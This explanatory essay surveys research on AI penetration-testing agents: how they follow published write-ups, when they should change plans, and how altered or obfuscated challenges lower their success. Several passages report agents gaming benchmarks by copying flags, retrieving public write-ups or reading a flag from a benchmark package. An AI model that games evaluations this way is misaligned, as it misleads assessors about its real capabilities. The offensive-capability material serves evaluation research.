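# How AI agents adapt attack plans when a target differs from its published description

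## In what ways does a real target differ from its textbook description?

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. Testers usually start with reconnaissance, then scan the target for flaws, exploit one of them, gain higher privileges, move on to neighbouring machines, and write a report. Since 2023 researchers have handed more and more of this work to language models. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 papers on the subject from 2023 and 37 from 2025. In early systems such as PentestGPT, the model proposed a step, and a human carried it out and copied back the result. Later systems carry out the steps without a human.

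A system of the later sort is an agent, a language model that works in a loop, making tool calls and reading the results before it chooses the next one. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and instructions. Some scaffolds split the work between a planner, which decides what to try, and an executor, which tries it. The choice of scaffold matters a lot. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, in 15 scaffolds on the same 22 challenges, and it scored 88 points in one and 42 in another. Results from experiments on changing plans therefore apply to the model and scaffold together.

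Much of the knowledge a model applies to a target comes from public documentation, security advisories and write-ups, which are published accounts of how somebody compromised a particular challenge or system. Some scaffolds also keep a searchable library of this material for the agent to consult during an attack. Write-ups tend to leave out failed attempts. They report the route that worked on one machine, and their writers have no reason to list every condition that held there. CYBER-ZERO, a training method that Peng and colleagues describe, uses a language model to reconstruct the trial and error behind published solutions.

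Write-ups usually describe capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are deliberately vulnerable tasks that a player solves by recovering a secret string, the flag. CTFs are attractive for testing AI because scoring requires only a string match. The drawback, according to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the work of the British government's AI testing institute, is that people play these challenges competitively and publish their solutions, so the answers are effectively online. His team has since moved towards cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines for testing multi-step attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network in which the attacker finally extracts data from a protected database.

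A range isn't necessarily realistic, though. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) criticize ordinary ranges because nothing in them changes except in response to the attacker, which leaves "a puzzle with a fixed solution". Someone can publish that solution, and the paper reports that agents retrieved write-ups during its experiments.

### What counts as an agent's plan

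An agent's plan is easiest to find when the agent states it. Peng and colleagues sort stated plans into linear sequences of phases, trees, and graphs. In a tree, each branch is a candidate route, and the agent can back up to a fork when a route fails. A graph records how tasks depend on one another and lets several routes meet.

Many agents never state a plan. They reason, act, read the result and repeat, and the growing transcript is the only record of where they are heading. The order of their actions still shows a plan of some sort, such as trying one flaw nine times and then looking for a password. When an agent does state a plan, its actions can differ from it. In the logs of a scaffold called CHYing, the planner typically offered two candidate routes with a confidence for each, and the agent in charge often just took the higher-rated one and left the other untried.

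The steps depend on assumptions, meaning everything that must be true of the target for them to work. Hardly anyone writes these down. CHECKMATE is an exception. It gives every action a list of preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which should hold after it, and uses a conventional planning program to find a sequence of actions. For most other agents, an assessor has to infer the assumptions from what the agent does.

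### Five kinds of deviation

Suppose a write-up describes how an attacker copied a small office's records in three steps. The attacker used a known flaw in a service on the office's internet-facing front machine to run commands there, found a password in a settings file on that machine, and used the password to open the records machine behind it. An agent whose training data or library includes the write-up now faces a different office that looks much the same.

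An agent attacking a real target may have little to go on besides the published description. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) points out that a real tester typically starts with little more than an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network, while existing benchmarks give the agent much more. The real target can differ from that description in five ways.

| What differs | Assumption that fails | What the agent would observe |
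|---|---|---|
| Software version or patch level | The service still has the flaw | A different version number, or an ordinary reply where the write-up reports access |
| Configuration | The office uses the settings that the author of the write-up found | The flaw works, but the settings file is missing, unreadable or free of passwords |
| Network layout | The front machine can reach the records machine directly | The password looks right, but the connection times out; a scan turns up unfamiliar machines |
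| Sound systems mixed with vulnerable ones | The machine under attack has a flaw to find | Test after test comes back clean |
| Defences or decoys | The target stays as it is, and what it displays is accurate | A route that worked a minute ago closes, or a password turns up with suspicious ease |

Software often displays its version, but the number doesn't always show whether a flaw is present, because an administrator can sometimes repair the flaw without changing the number. Close version numbers are also easy to mix up. Some scaffolds search their library by similarity of meaning, and Peng and colleagues warn that such a search can rate two version numbers as nearly identical even when the flaws that go with them are completely different.

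Differences in configuration are harder to handle. The flaw is real and the first step succeeds, so the agent has good evidence that the write-up applies. Then the second step fails for a reason that isn't in the write-up. Perhaps the service runs under an account that can't read the settings file, or the office keeps its passwords somewhere else. To the agent, this can look a lot like a mistake in its own command, which it would be sensible to correct and try again. If the configuration is different, however, the sensible response is to look for another way in.

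CTFs give almost no practice with network layout. Ghanem describes the typical challenge as a handful of containers (lightweight isolated environments that stand in for machines), all visible to one another, so a quick scan shows the whole network. A good range has firewalls between groups of machines, and clues in one part that only make sense in another. At the new office, the agent might have to find a third machine that connects to both the front machine and the records machine, with no sign of it in a three-step write-up.

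A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is built to have a solution, so a player who gets nowhere can safely conclude that he has missed something. The same conclusion can be wrong in a real office, where thirty-eight of forty machines may have no exploitable flaw. An agent that reasons like a CTF player will keep attacking a machine that has no flaw, and will treat accurate negative results as a reason to try harder. Ghanem lists the lack of substantive red herrings among the shortcomings of CTFs, and some newer benchmarks include firewalls and hosts with no exploitable flaw.

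A real target may also have active defenders and decoys. A defender, whether a person or another agent, may change a password during the attack, so that something the agent observed correctly is no longer true when the agent relies on it. A decoy, such as a planted password that opens nothing and sets off an alarm, is false from the start. An agent that reconsiders its plan only when something goes wrong can respond to a patched service or a blocked connection, but it may miss a decoy because the decoy looks like a success.

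An agent can't always tell which of these categories a difference belongs to. A timeout may come from a firewall between two parts of the network, a service that the office has switched off, or a defender who has just blocked the agent, and it looks the same to the agent in each case.

### Knowing, executing and noticing

An agent may fail against a target that differs from its published description because it doesn't know the technique, because it knows the technique but can't carry it out, or because it carries the technique out correctly without noticing that it doesn't apply to that target. All three failures score zero, so the score alone can't be used to tell them apart.

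*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) reports a gap between knowledge and execution, with about 70% success on measures of security knowledge and 20 to 40% in multi-step adversarial scenarios. The comparison is not quite fair. The knowledge tests consist largely of multiple-choice questions, while the 20 to 40% appears to be the share of machines that a model won in 20-minute matches, in which two teams of agents attacked each other's services while defending their own. In these matches, 40 to 50% of the machines ended in a tie, and two evenly matched opponents can't both win most of the machines, however good they are. A low share of wins is therefore weak evidence about whether either side could carry out the attacks, although the paper also reports that its timelines of the matches show little offensive success.

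Their paper also includes a better comparison, of the same model on separate tests. Alias1 scored 89% on CyberMetric, a knowledge test, but solved only 31% of Cybench's CTF challenges and 50% of the cyber-range challenges. These results call for some caution because Alias Robotics, the company behind the paper, makes alias1, but GPT-5 shows the same pattern, scoring 87%, 28% and 60% on the three tests.

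These numbers are out of date. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who include several of the same people, cite a 2026 result of 93% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap on that set has more or less closed for the strongest models. It is harder to say whether they got better at executing techniques in general or at a fixed set of public challenges.

Peng and colleagues observed the gap between identifying a flaw and exploiting it within a single task, which avoids comparing a knowledge test with a practical attack. Each of the 15 frameworks made two attempts at a challenge involving a publicly documented flaw. In 5 of the 30 runs, the agent found the software version but never connected it with the flaw. In 17, it identified the right flaw but couldn't produce a working attack. The remaining 8 runs succeeded.

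The flaw was present in that challenge, so the runs don't show whether an agent would notice if it were missing. Another challenge in the same study comes closer to testing this. Two scaffolds drew on library material about a login-token flaw that had nothing to do with the solution, and both pursued it. One dropped it in time to capture the flag, while the other spent a long time on it before turning to the right part of the site.

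Four of six scaffolds scored higher without their libraries than with them, which Peng and colleagues blame on this kind of mismatch. One of the four, Cruiser, scored 42 points with its library and 57 without it. The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Cruiser completed a library search in only 9 of its runs, fewer than 21%, so bad material could account for the whole 15-point difference only if it spoiled most of the runs where it appeared. Some of the difference may also be luck, since there were only two runs per challenge.

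Agents may have particular trouble noticing that a target differs from its description. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, analysed 28 systems and found that agents have no running estimate of how difficult a task is. They over-commit to low-value branches and use up their context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, before they complete the attack. These problems occurred largely regardless of the underlying model. An agent that can't judge how hard a step is will presumably also struggle to recognise when one is impossible.

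### Why assessors care

People who assess AI systems use scores on test targets to judge what an agent could do to real ones. If agents fail when a target differs from its published description, scores on textbook targets overstate the risk. In their survey, He and colleagues conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world capability. They add that pass-or-fail scoring doesn't show whether a gain came from real reasoning or from adaptation to the test environment.

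A test that stops too early can also understate what a patient attacker could achieve with an agent. The agent may fail on its first three routes at the new office and succeed on the fourth, in which case a short test may record only the failures. Time and token limits vary widely between tests. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues staged matches that lasted 20 minutes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that a run on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and that the scoring gave credit for each of nine milestones.

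*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends that assessments test exploration, planning and strategic decisions in environments complex enough to require them. This helps, but a more complex environment doesn't by itself show whether a given score is too high or too low. Two agents might both fail at the new office in the first hour, one because it is still repeating the three steps in the write-up, and the other because it has mapped half the network but hasn't yet found the way through. An assessor who reads only the final scores would rate them as equally risky.

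## When should a plan change, and why might a model keep it?

Repeating a failed step is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the agent at the new office tries to exploit the known flaw on the front machine and gets nothing useful back. If the agent made an error, such as getting a setting wrong, it should retry the step. If the office differs from the one in the write-up in a way that prevents the step from working, the agent should try another route. If the machine has no weakness at all, it should stop and report that.

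The agent may see the same reply in all three cases, so it has to judge how likely each explanation is and revise that judgement as it sees more failures.

### How many failures should it take?

Bayes' rule sets out how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, which here just means a probability. For the belief that the office matches the write-up, the rule is:

P(match given failure) = P(failure given match) × P(match) ÷ P(failure)

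Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the office matches its description, and the step works 70% of the time on a matching office and never on any other. The probability that the office matches but the agent botches the step is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that the office doesn't match is 0.2. The total probability of failure is 0.44, so after one failure the agent should be about 55% sure that the office matches (0.24 / 0.44).

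Whether the agent should retry depends on its alternatives. Suppose another route takes the same effort and works 25% of the time, whether or not the office matches the write-up.

| Failures so far | Belief in a match | Chance that the next try works | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 56% | Follow the write-up |
| 1 | 55% | 38% | Retry |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | Switch |
| 3 | 10% | 7% | Switch |

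The agent should retry once and then switch, but the switch doesn't have to be permanent. If the other route also fails and the agent has nothing better, the old route's 19% chance may be the best one left, so returning to it isn't necessarily a failure to adapt.

The numbers also depend on how good the agent is at the step. If it succeeds only 40% of the time on a matching target, each failure is weaker evidence of a mismatch, and after two failures it should still be 59% sure that the target matches. A less skilled agent therefore has more reason to keep believing the write-up. Deng and colleagues found that agents have no running estimate of how difficult a task is, and without one an agent can't tell how much a failure should count.

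An agent that starts by giving zero probability to a machine being sound will never conclude that it is, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, and zero times anything is zero. If the agent brings the CTF player's belief that every machine has a flaw to a real network, it will never stop trying to break into a sound machine.

### When failures share a cause

The table treats each try as independent, which is often wrong. If the agent made a mistake in a command and sends the same command again, it will probably get the same result. In the extreme case, where the result is certain to repeat, the second failure adds no information. The agent should still be 55% sure that the office matches, but a third identical try has no chance of working.

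*Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) shows how a planning program can keep repeating an attack that won't work. If the program gives an attack a 30% chance of success and treats each attempt as independent, it will calculate that enough attempts are certain to succeed, even against a machine that doesn't have the flaw. To prevent this, Hoffmann allows each attack only once per machine. This rule assumes that the machine's configuration stays fixed and determines the result, which he admits is a simplification because some attacks also depend on what is running at the time. An agent that writes its own commands needs a looser rule, such as retrying only after it has changed something that could have caused the failure.

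Separate routes can also fail for the same reason. Suppose the 25% route also works only if the office matches the write-up. Two failures on the original route are then evidence against both routes, and the alternative's chance of success falls to about 8%, below the 19% for another retry. Switching helps only if the new route depends on a different assumption. An agent that tries variations on the same step may look flexible while still relying on the same assumption.

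### How planning research models the problem

Older planning tools for penetration testing scanned a network extensively, then planned an attack on the configuration that seemed most likely. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2011), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, proposed treating the attack as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the attacker can't see the true state of the system, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates those probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions for their expected reward. A scan takes time and captures nothing, but it is worth running when the result could change the next action. A failed attack is also an observation, and may give the attacker as much information as a scan.

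*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2013) gives a small example. An attacker knows two attacks, each on a different program on the same machine, and a single protection setting blocks both if it is on. Breaking in earns 100 points, and every action subtracts 10. After an initial scan, the second attack has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is about 10 points (100 × 0.2 − 10). If the attacker tries the first attack and it fails, the protection setting is the likely explanation. The second attack's chance of working then drops to about 5%, and its expected value to about −5 points.

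At that point the attacker should either find something that the setting doesn't block or quit. The model treats quitting as an ordinary action worth zero points, which the attacker takes when every other action has a negative expected value. This rule defines precisely when to stop, which comparing two routes couldn't do. The right moment to stop also depends on the value of the target. A 5% chance at a prize of 1,000 points, for example, would be well worth taking.

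The full calculation quickly becomes unmanageable because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Sarraute and colleagues therefore solved the problem one machine at a time and combined the answers. In simulations on networks small enough for the exact method, this shortcut lost about 2% of the attack's value on average and 14.1% at worst. With around 100 simulated machines and 100 attacks, the shortcut took less than 37 seconds.

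The weak point of this approach is the starting belief. Sarraute and colleagues derived theirs from a simple model of how often people update software, and Hoffmann later called the question of where to get such a belief "wide open". A write-up gives a language model something like a starting belief, but without probabilities. The approach is still in use. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes penetration testing in much the same terms, as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns from rewards.

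An agent can also plan without probabilities by guessing whatever it doesn't know, planning all the way to the goal, and replanning only when the environment rejects an action. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) calls this aggressive planning. A conservative planner uses only facts that it has observed or that the task description states, so it usually plans as far as an intermediate goal, such as an unexplored room, and then plans again. An agent that follows a write-up is planning aggressively. This is efficient when most of the guesses are right and a rejected action does little harm, but in an attack a rejected action may set off an alarm.

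Replanning also requires an expectation to check, such as CHECKMATE's list of the effects that each action in its plan should have. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) used two physical robots to test a language model that plans, acts and monitors the results. According to the paper, checking is easier than the other half of the job, which is keeping beliefs up to date when sensors are noisy and the world changes for reasons outside the robot's model.

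Researchers disagree about whether a language model can update its beliefs about a target just by reading its own transcript. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that it can. If a failed attack crashes a server, a rule-based program has to delete its old facts about the server, while a language model can simply disregard them. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that no amount of reasoning over raw text replaces a running summary like those updated with Bayes' rule. The first view is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it seems to assume that the model will disregard the right observations. The model should still remember, for example, that it has failed twice at the same step.

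### Remembered knowledge against new evidence

One proposed reason a model keeps a bad plan is that what it learned in training overrides what it has just read. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested for it by first identifying each model's beliefs, which they defined as answers the model gave consistently across several phrasings of a question. They then showed the model passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible explanation was the planet's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party.

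When told to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its training. This shows that the models drew on memory even when told to use only the passage. But there is some reason to reject an absurd claim, such as a dance party on Phobos, and an attacking agent is more likely to encounter something mundane, like an unfamiliar version number.

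The same experiment also showed the opposite failure. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% if the passage was absurd, and 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted its memory. So a plausible contradiction can easily lead a model to answer against what it knows, even when it has been told to ignore the passage.

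Earlier studies disagree just as sharply. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In one, models held to memory 47% of the time when given passages in which researchers had only swapped one name for another. In the other, models followed the new text 96% of the time when given fluent passages arguing for a different answer. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

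An agent gets most of its evidence from tools, and it may favor that evidence heavily over what it remembers. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked models 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with a tool result that the researchers had made right or wrong. When the tool result was wrong, four instruction-tuned models kept a correct remembered answer in only 6.5 to 17.1% of cases. They followed a correct tool result in 86.0 to 93.1% of the cases where their own answer had been wrong. Further training didn't reliably help. One version raised the rate at which a Mistral model kept its correct answers from 10.9% to 53.4%, but cut its use of correct tool results from 86.0% to 57.9%.

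These were small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger ones. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) compared seven models and found fewer conflicts in the larger ones. But it didn't establish whether the memory or the tool was right, so it can't show that larger models resolve conflicts better.

None of these experiments involved an attack. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) comes closer by studying knowledge conflicts in code generation, where a model's knowledge of software can be out of date. Conflicts during an attack are usually less direct, though. A tool in *MemToC* returns a different answer, but an agent whose connection times out has to infer that the write-up is wrong. Even a model that trusts every tool result could fail to make that inference.

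### Fixation on a familiar method

Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect for the habit of sticking with a familiar method when a better one is available. In a classic experiment, people who had learned a complicated way of measuring out water with jugs kept using it on problems that had a simple solution.

Early tests leave it largely unclear whether language models fixate. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, collected 618 word-grouping puzzles with deliberate red herrings from a British quiz show and found that GPT-4 did much worse than expert humans. But a model can fail a hard puzzle for many reasons other than fixation. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, came closer to the jug experiment by giving models sums that needed a long method before sums that had a shortcut. Fixation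 should have made the shortcut sums harder, but when the test didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o went from two correct out of six to four.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test in medicine, using 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the decisive symptoms, so that the correct diagnosis changes. Among pairs where the model had diagnosed the first description correctly, GPT-5 gave the same diagnosis for the second 51.87% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.90% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 42.98%. The paper's other figures imply that GPT-5 gave the correct new diagnosis in only about 29% of these pairs and some third answer in the remaining 19% or so.

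Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, in which two diagnoses had been almost equally probable, and GPT-5 got only 54.30% of the originals right. Newer models have also replaced all three. Still, doctors reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid, so bad questions can't explain most of the errors.

The researchers used three models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to vet the altered cases, and kept a case only if at least two of the three agreed that it pointed to the new diagnosis. Apparently the models could often recognise the right answer when somebody suggested it, but didn't think of it themselves. An agent facing a patched service might similarly accept that the service is patched when told, but be slow to consider the possibility on its own.

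A model making a diagnosis from a written description can't investigate, whereas an attacking agent can. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested agents that could investigate, planting solutions to the tasks in their working environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79 to 81% of runs but used it in only 37 to 50% of cases. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%.

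Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look to the environment for information they expect and don't use what they find to revise their strategy. The AppWorld figure is striking, but an agent might also notice a ready-made solution and choose not to use it because doing so looks like cheating.

Both tests were outside security. The closest observation in a security task is probably from Peng and colleagues, who saw two scaffolds pursue an irrelevant login-token flaw. That idea came from the scaffolds' libraries, though, so it doesn't show that the model fixated on a method it remembered from training.

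### Repetition in the transcript

An agent's model chooses each action by continuing the transcript of what the agent has done so far. After three failed attempts at one step, much of the transcript is about that step, and another similar attempt may be the most likely continuation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied a related effect it calls self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely.

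The experiment removed planning, so the models only had to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which builds on the experiment, errors in the history caused further errors in Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, regardless of size. The effect disappeared in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Prompting a model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing it only its most recent turns helped considerably in tests on Gemma 3 12B.

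Keeping a running total is very different from following an attack plan. A mistake in addition is an error of execution, while a stuck agent may carry out every step correctly but be following the wrong plan. Also, if reasoning before each answer removes the effect, agents built on reasoning models may largely avoid it.

There is also evidence that models can recover from their own mistakes over long runs. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined 119 successful model runs on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The models reached 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 of them (76%). They also recovered from 728 of 822 failed attempts. Human players corrected 11 of their 15 wrong conclusions (73%). The model figures cover only successful runs, though, and a run in which the model never gave up a wrong idea would be less likely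 to succeed.

Hiding old turns may stop an agent from repeating itself, but it also hides evidence from an attacking agent. After two failures, the agent at the office should be only 26% sure that the target matches the write-up. If its scaffold hides both failures, it may go back to the write-up as confident as it was at the start. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* limits the remedy to tasks in which early turns don't matter later. A short record of what the agent has tried, and what each failure implies, would keep the evidence without all the repetition. This record would be close to the running summary that *Belief-State Engine* says language-model agents lack.

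## Do agents still succeed when a familiar challenge is altered?

An agent may score well on public CTFs because its model was trained on the solutions, which researchers call contamination, or because the agent found them online during the test. Either way, the score is poor evidence of how the agent would handle a target that differs from the published one. Researchers can get better evidence by altering a known challenge in a controlled way and comparing the agent's scores on the two versions.

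### How much of a score comes from known solutions?

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, measured how web search affects an agent's success rate. They added web search to an existing agent, D-CIPHER, and ran both versions on NYU CTF Bench, a set of challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The version with web search solved 24.07% of the challenges, and the original solved 12.59%.

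Human players search the web too, so a higher score isn't suspicious in itself. But the logs contained 71 attempts at cheating, which the researchers define as relying on an existing solution to the same challenge. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in 8 it used a write-up. One agent installed a software package published with the benchmark and read the flag from it. If 180 challenges were attempted with three models, which fits the percentages, the gap between the two versions is 62 solves. Copied flags could account for nearly all of that gap, though some of the 63 may have been repeats.

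Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a similar problem in tests on Dante, a commercial practice lab with 15 machines and 27 flags. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags. A team of cooperating agents captured 19, but it had retrieved public write-ups, and the researchers could verify only 14 of its flags as legitimate. The team therefore showed no verified advantage over the single agent. Telling the agents not to cheat reduced the behaviour, but the researchers recommend cutting test environments off from the internet or tracking where each flag came from.

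Cutting the connection doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Lee and colleagues tried to measure how much that knowledge helps by telling the plain agent not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. Across two models, its successes fell from 49 out of 360 to 35. They see this as a sign of contamination, but the evidence is weak. The difference is only 14 solves, the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, and it isn't clear that a model can tell which of its ideas come from memory.

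Their main remedy is to test agents in live competitions, where the challenges are new and have no published solutions. CTFusion enters all the agents under one team account, tracks each agent's progress separately, and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge to avoid distorting the scoreboard. In five competitions in 2025, agents solved an average of 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. The live challenges may also have been harder. Public difficulty ratings were broadly comparable, but they are coarse, and the researchers say they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination. The models tested (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are also well behind today's.

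In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) audited the full records of 1,435 attempts by six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four collections. They used language models to label the steps and search for evidence that the agent had exploited the target before the flag appeared, and human experts checked a sample. The audit found such evidence for 62 to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the collection.

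Agents got some of the remaining flags without cheating. Some challenges leave the flag where an agent can read it without attacking anything, and sometimes an agent works out the flag in its reasoning. The human reviewers examined all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning and judged that the agent had derived 115 and recalled 9 from training.

Nine is a tiny share of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, so strong models apparently don't often recite memorised flags. A remembered method is much harder to detect, because an agent that correctly follows the steps it recalls from a write-up leaves much the same record as one that worked them out itself. The audit would probably count both as genuine.

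Testing on recent material avoids the problem of memorization for a while. *PentestEval* (2025) sorts its tasks by whether the vulnerability became public before or after each model's training cutoff. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that the newest models have cutoffs in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of newer tasks. The review also cites evidence that models have memorized older tasks. Given only a bug's description, models found the faulty file up to 76% of the time in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with up to 53% in other software.

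New challenges show what an agent can do without a remembered solution, but the agent in the earlier office example has one and needs to find out whether it still applies. To test this, an assessor needs an altered version of a challenge that the agent may well recognise.

### Rewriting a challenge but keeping its solution

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built Evolve-CTF, a tool that makes altered versions of challenges written in Python. They began with 38 challenges from two public collections, Cybench and InterCode-CTF, and kept those that four strong models could solve reliably, since altering a challenge that no model can solve would reveal nothing. They also removed several with broken files or unusable reference solutions, which left 16. Most are easy. In one, the player only has to disable a line that makes the program exit early.

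The tool can alter a challenge in three ways:

- It can rename every variable, function and class.
- It can insert material that has no effect, namely loops that never run, conditions that are never true, functions that nothing calls, or irrelevant comments. It inserts one of these four kinds or all of them together.
- It can pass the result through an obfuscator, a program that makes code hard to read, in this case by renaming everything, encrypting the text strings and compressing the file.

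Each challenge has 24 versions, including the original, because there are two options for renaming, six for insertion (none, one of the four kinds, or all four) and two for obfuscation. The tool runs the reference solution on every version to confirm that it still works.

The researchers tested nine models, four of them also at a high reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration tried every version five times, for a total of 1,040 attempts at each type of alteration. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, submitted three wrong ones or used up 200,000 tokens. (The InterCode challenges also had a limit of 50 messages.)

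| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Renaming only | 97.3% |
| One kind of insertion | 88.5–97.0% |
| Renaming and one kind of insertion | 81.2–96.1% |
| All four kinds of insertion | 64.0% |
| Renaming and all four kinds of insertion | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation, alone or with other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

As the first few rows show, renaming everything lowered the agents' success rate by less than one percentage point, which suggests they did not rely heavily on recognising a familiar name or a familiar-looking block of code. Among single insertions, loops lowered the success rate most.

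The drop to 64% is more surprising, because the combined version contains less of each kind of inserted code and is about as long as a version with only one kind. So the extra length can't explain the drop. The mixture itself seems harder to read, perhaps because the tool can place one kind of useless code inside another.

The averages for the hardest versions slightly overstate how well agents handle most of the challenges. Three of the 16 require little more than running the supplied file, which works however unreadable the file is, and nearly every model solved every version of them. If we assume a perfect score on those three, the success rate on the other 13 was about 56% with all four insertions and only 5 to 12% with obfuscation.

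The obfuscation apparently left each challenge's instructions and flag unchanged, so a model that had memorised the flag could still have submitted it. Success was so low that few models can have done so.

### Were the agents working harder or getting lost?

The agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original challenges and 8,776 on the versions with all four insertions. Much of the increase came from searching files for keywords and reading the lines around each match, which is a sensible way to find the important part of a cluttered program. Renaming barely changed the number of calls. Honarvar and colleagues report that 97.9% of failures hit the token limit and 1.1% came from submitting three wrong flags. They infer that the alterations make agents work harder but don't typically lead them into faulty reasoning.

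I'd expect that of many runs, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

An agent stuck on a wrong idea will also use up its tokens without submitting a flag, so running out of tokens doesn't show whether an agent was making progress. The researchers read only a few transcripts closely. In one failed run on an obfuscated challenge, the model quickly recognized that the code was compressed and wrote a script to decompress it, but the script contained a syntax error. The error led the model to abandon a correct plan too early, rather than persist too long with a wrong one, and it tried several ineffective approaches before producing a working script. By then it had used too much of its budget to finish.

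Some of these runs might have succeeded with a larger budget, as the paper acknowledges. Setting reasoning to high made little difference overall. It slightly worsened results for two of the four models tested this way, somewhat improved them for one and hardly changed them for the other. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on the harder versions.

### Rearranging the code of real software

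Programmers regularly reorganise code without changing what it does, and an undiscovered flaw can survive many such edits. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, noticed that an agent might find a flaw in one version of a program and miss it in the next. For example, two adjacent versions of the networking library Mongoose behaved identically, but in the second a programmer had moved a few lines into a separate function. The agent found the flaw in the first version but followed false leads in the second until its budget ran out.

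An agent that solves a task only some of the time will produce flips like this by chance, so the controlled experiment that followed is more informative. The researchers collected about 2,000 real edits to C and C++ programs, used a language model to describe each edit in general terms, and grouped the descriptions into 48 types. They tested the 21 most common types. One moves repeated code into a shared function, and another adds checks before the program uses memory.

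Another language model then applied each type of edit to programs from CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in open-source software. After every edit, the researchers rebuilt the program, ran its own tests, and confirmed that the original flaw was still there. The agent received the code with no description of the flaw. To succeed, it had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one, normally within $2 of model use or 100 steps.

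GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, performed best of the six combinations of model and scaffold, but its success rate fell from 63.3% on the original code to an average of 36.8% on the edited code. Across all six combinations, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. Applying three types of edit to the same program lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 20.0%.

A larger budget helped somewhat, but with four times the usual amount, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored about 20 points lower on the edited code than on the original. In another test, the agent could first rewrite the code to make the flaw easier to find. When the researchers told it which change they had made, it regained an average of 25.9 points against artificial changes such as renaming, but only 3.5 points against the natural edits.

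These rates probably come from a small number of programs. An appendix describes a selection of 186 tasks, but the paper's measurements of the edits cover only 17 or 18 programs for each type. Rates such as 58.3% and 63.3% would fit about 20 tasks with three runs each. If so, each task would account for five percentage points. The overall drop is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the 21 edit types is much less reliable.

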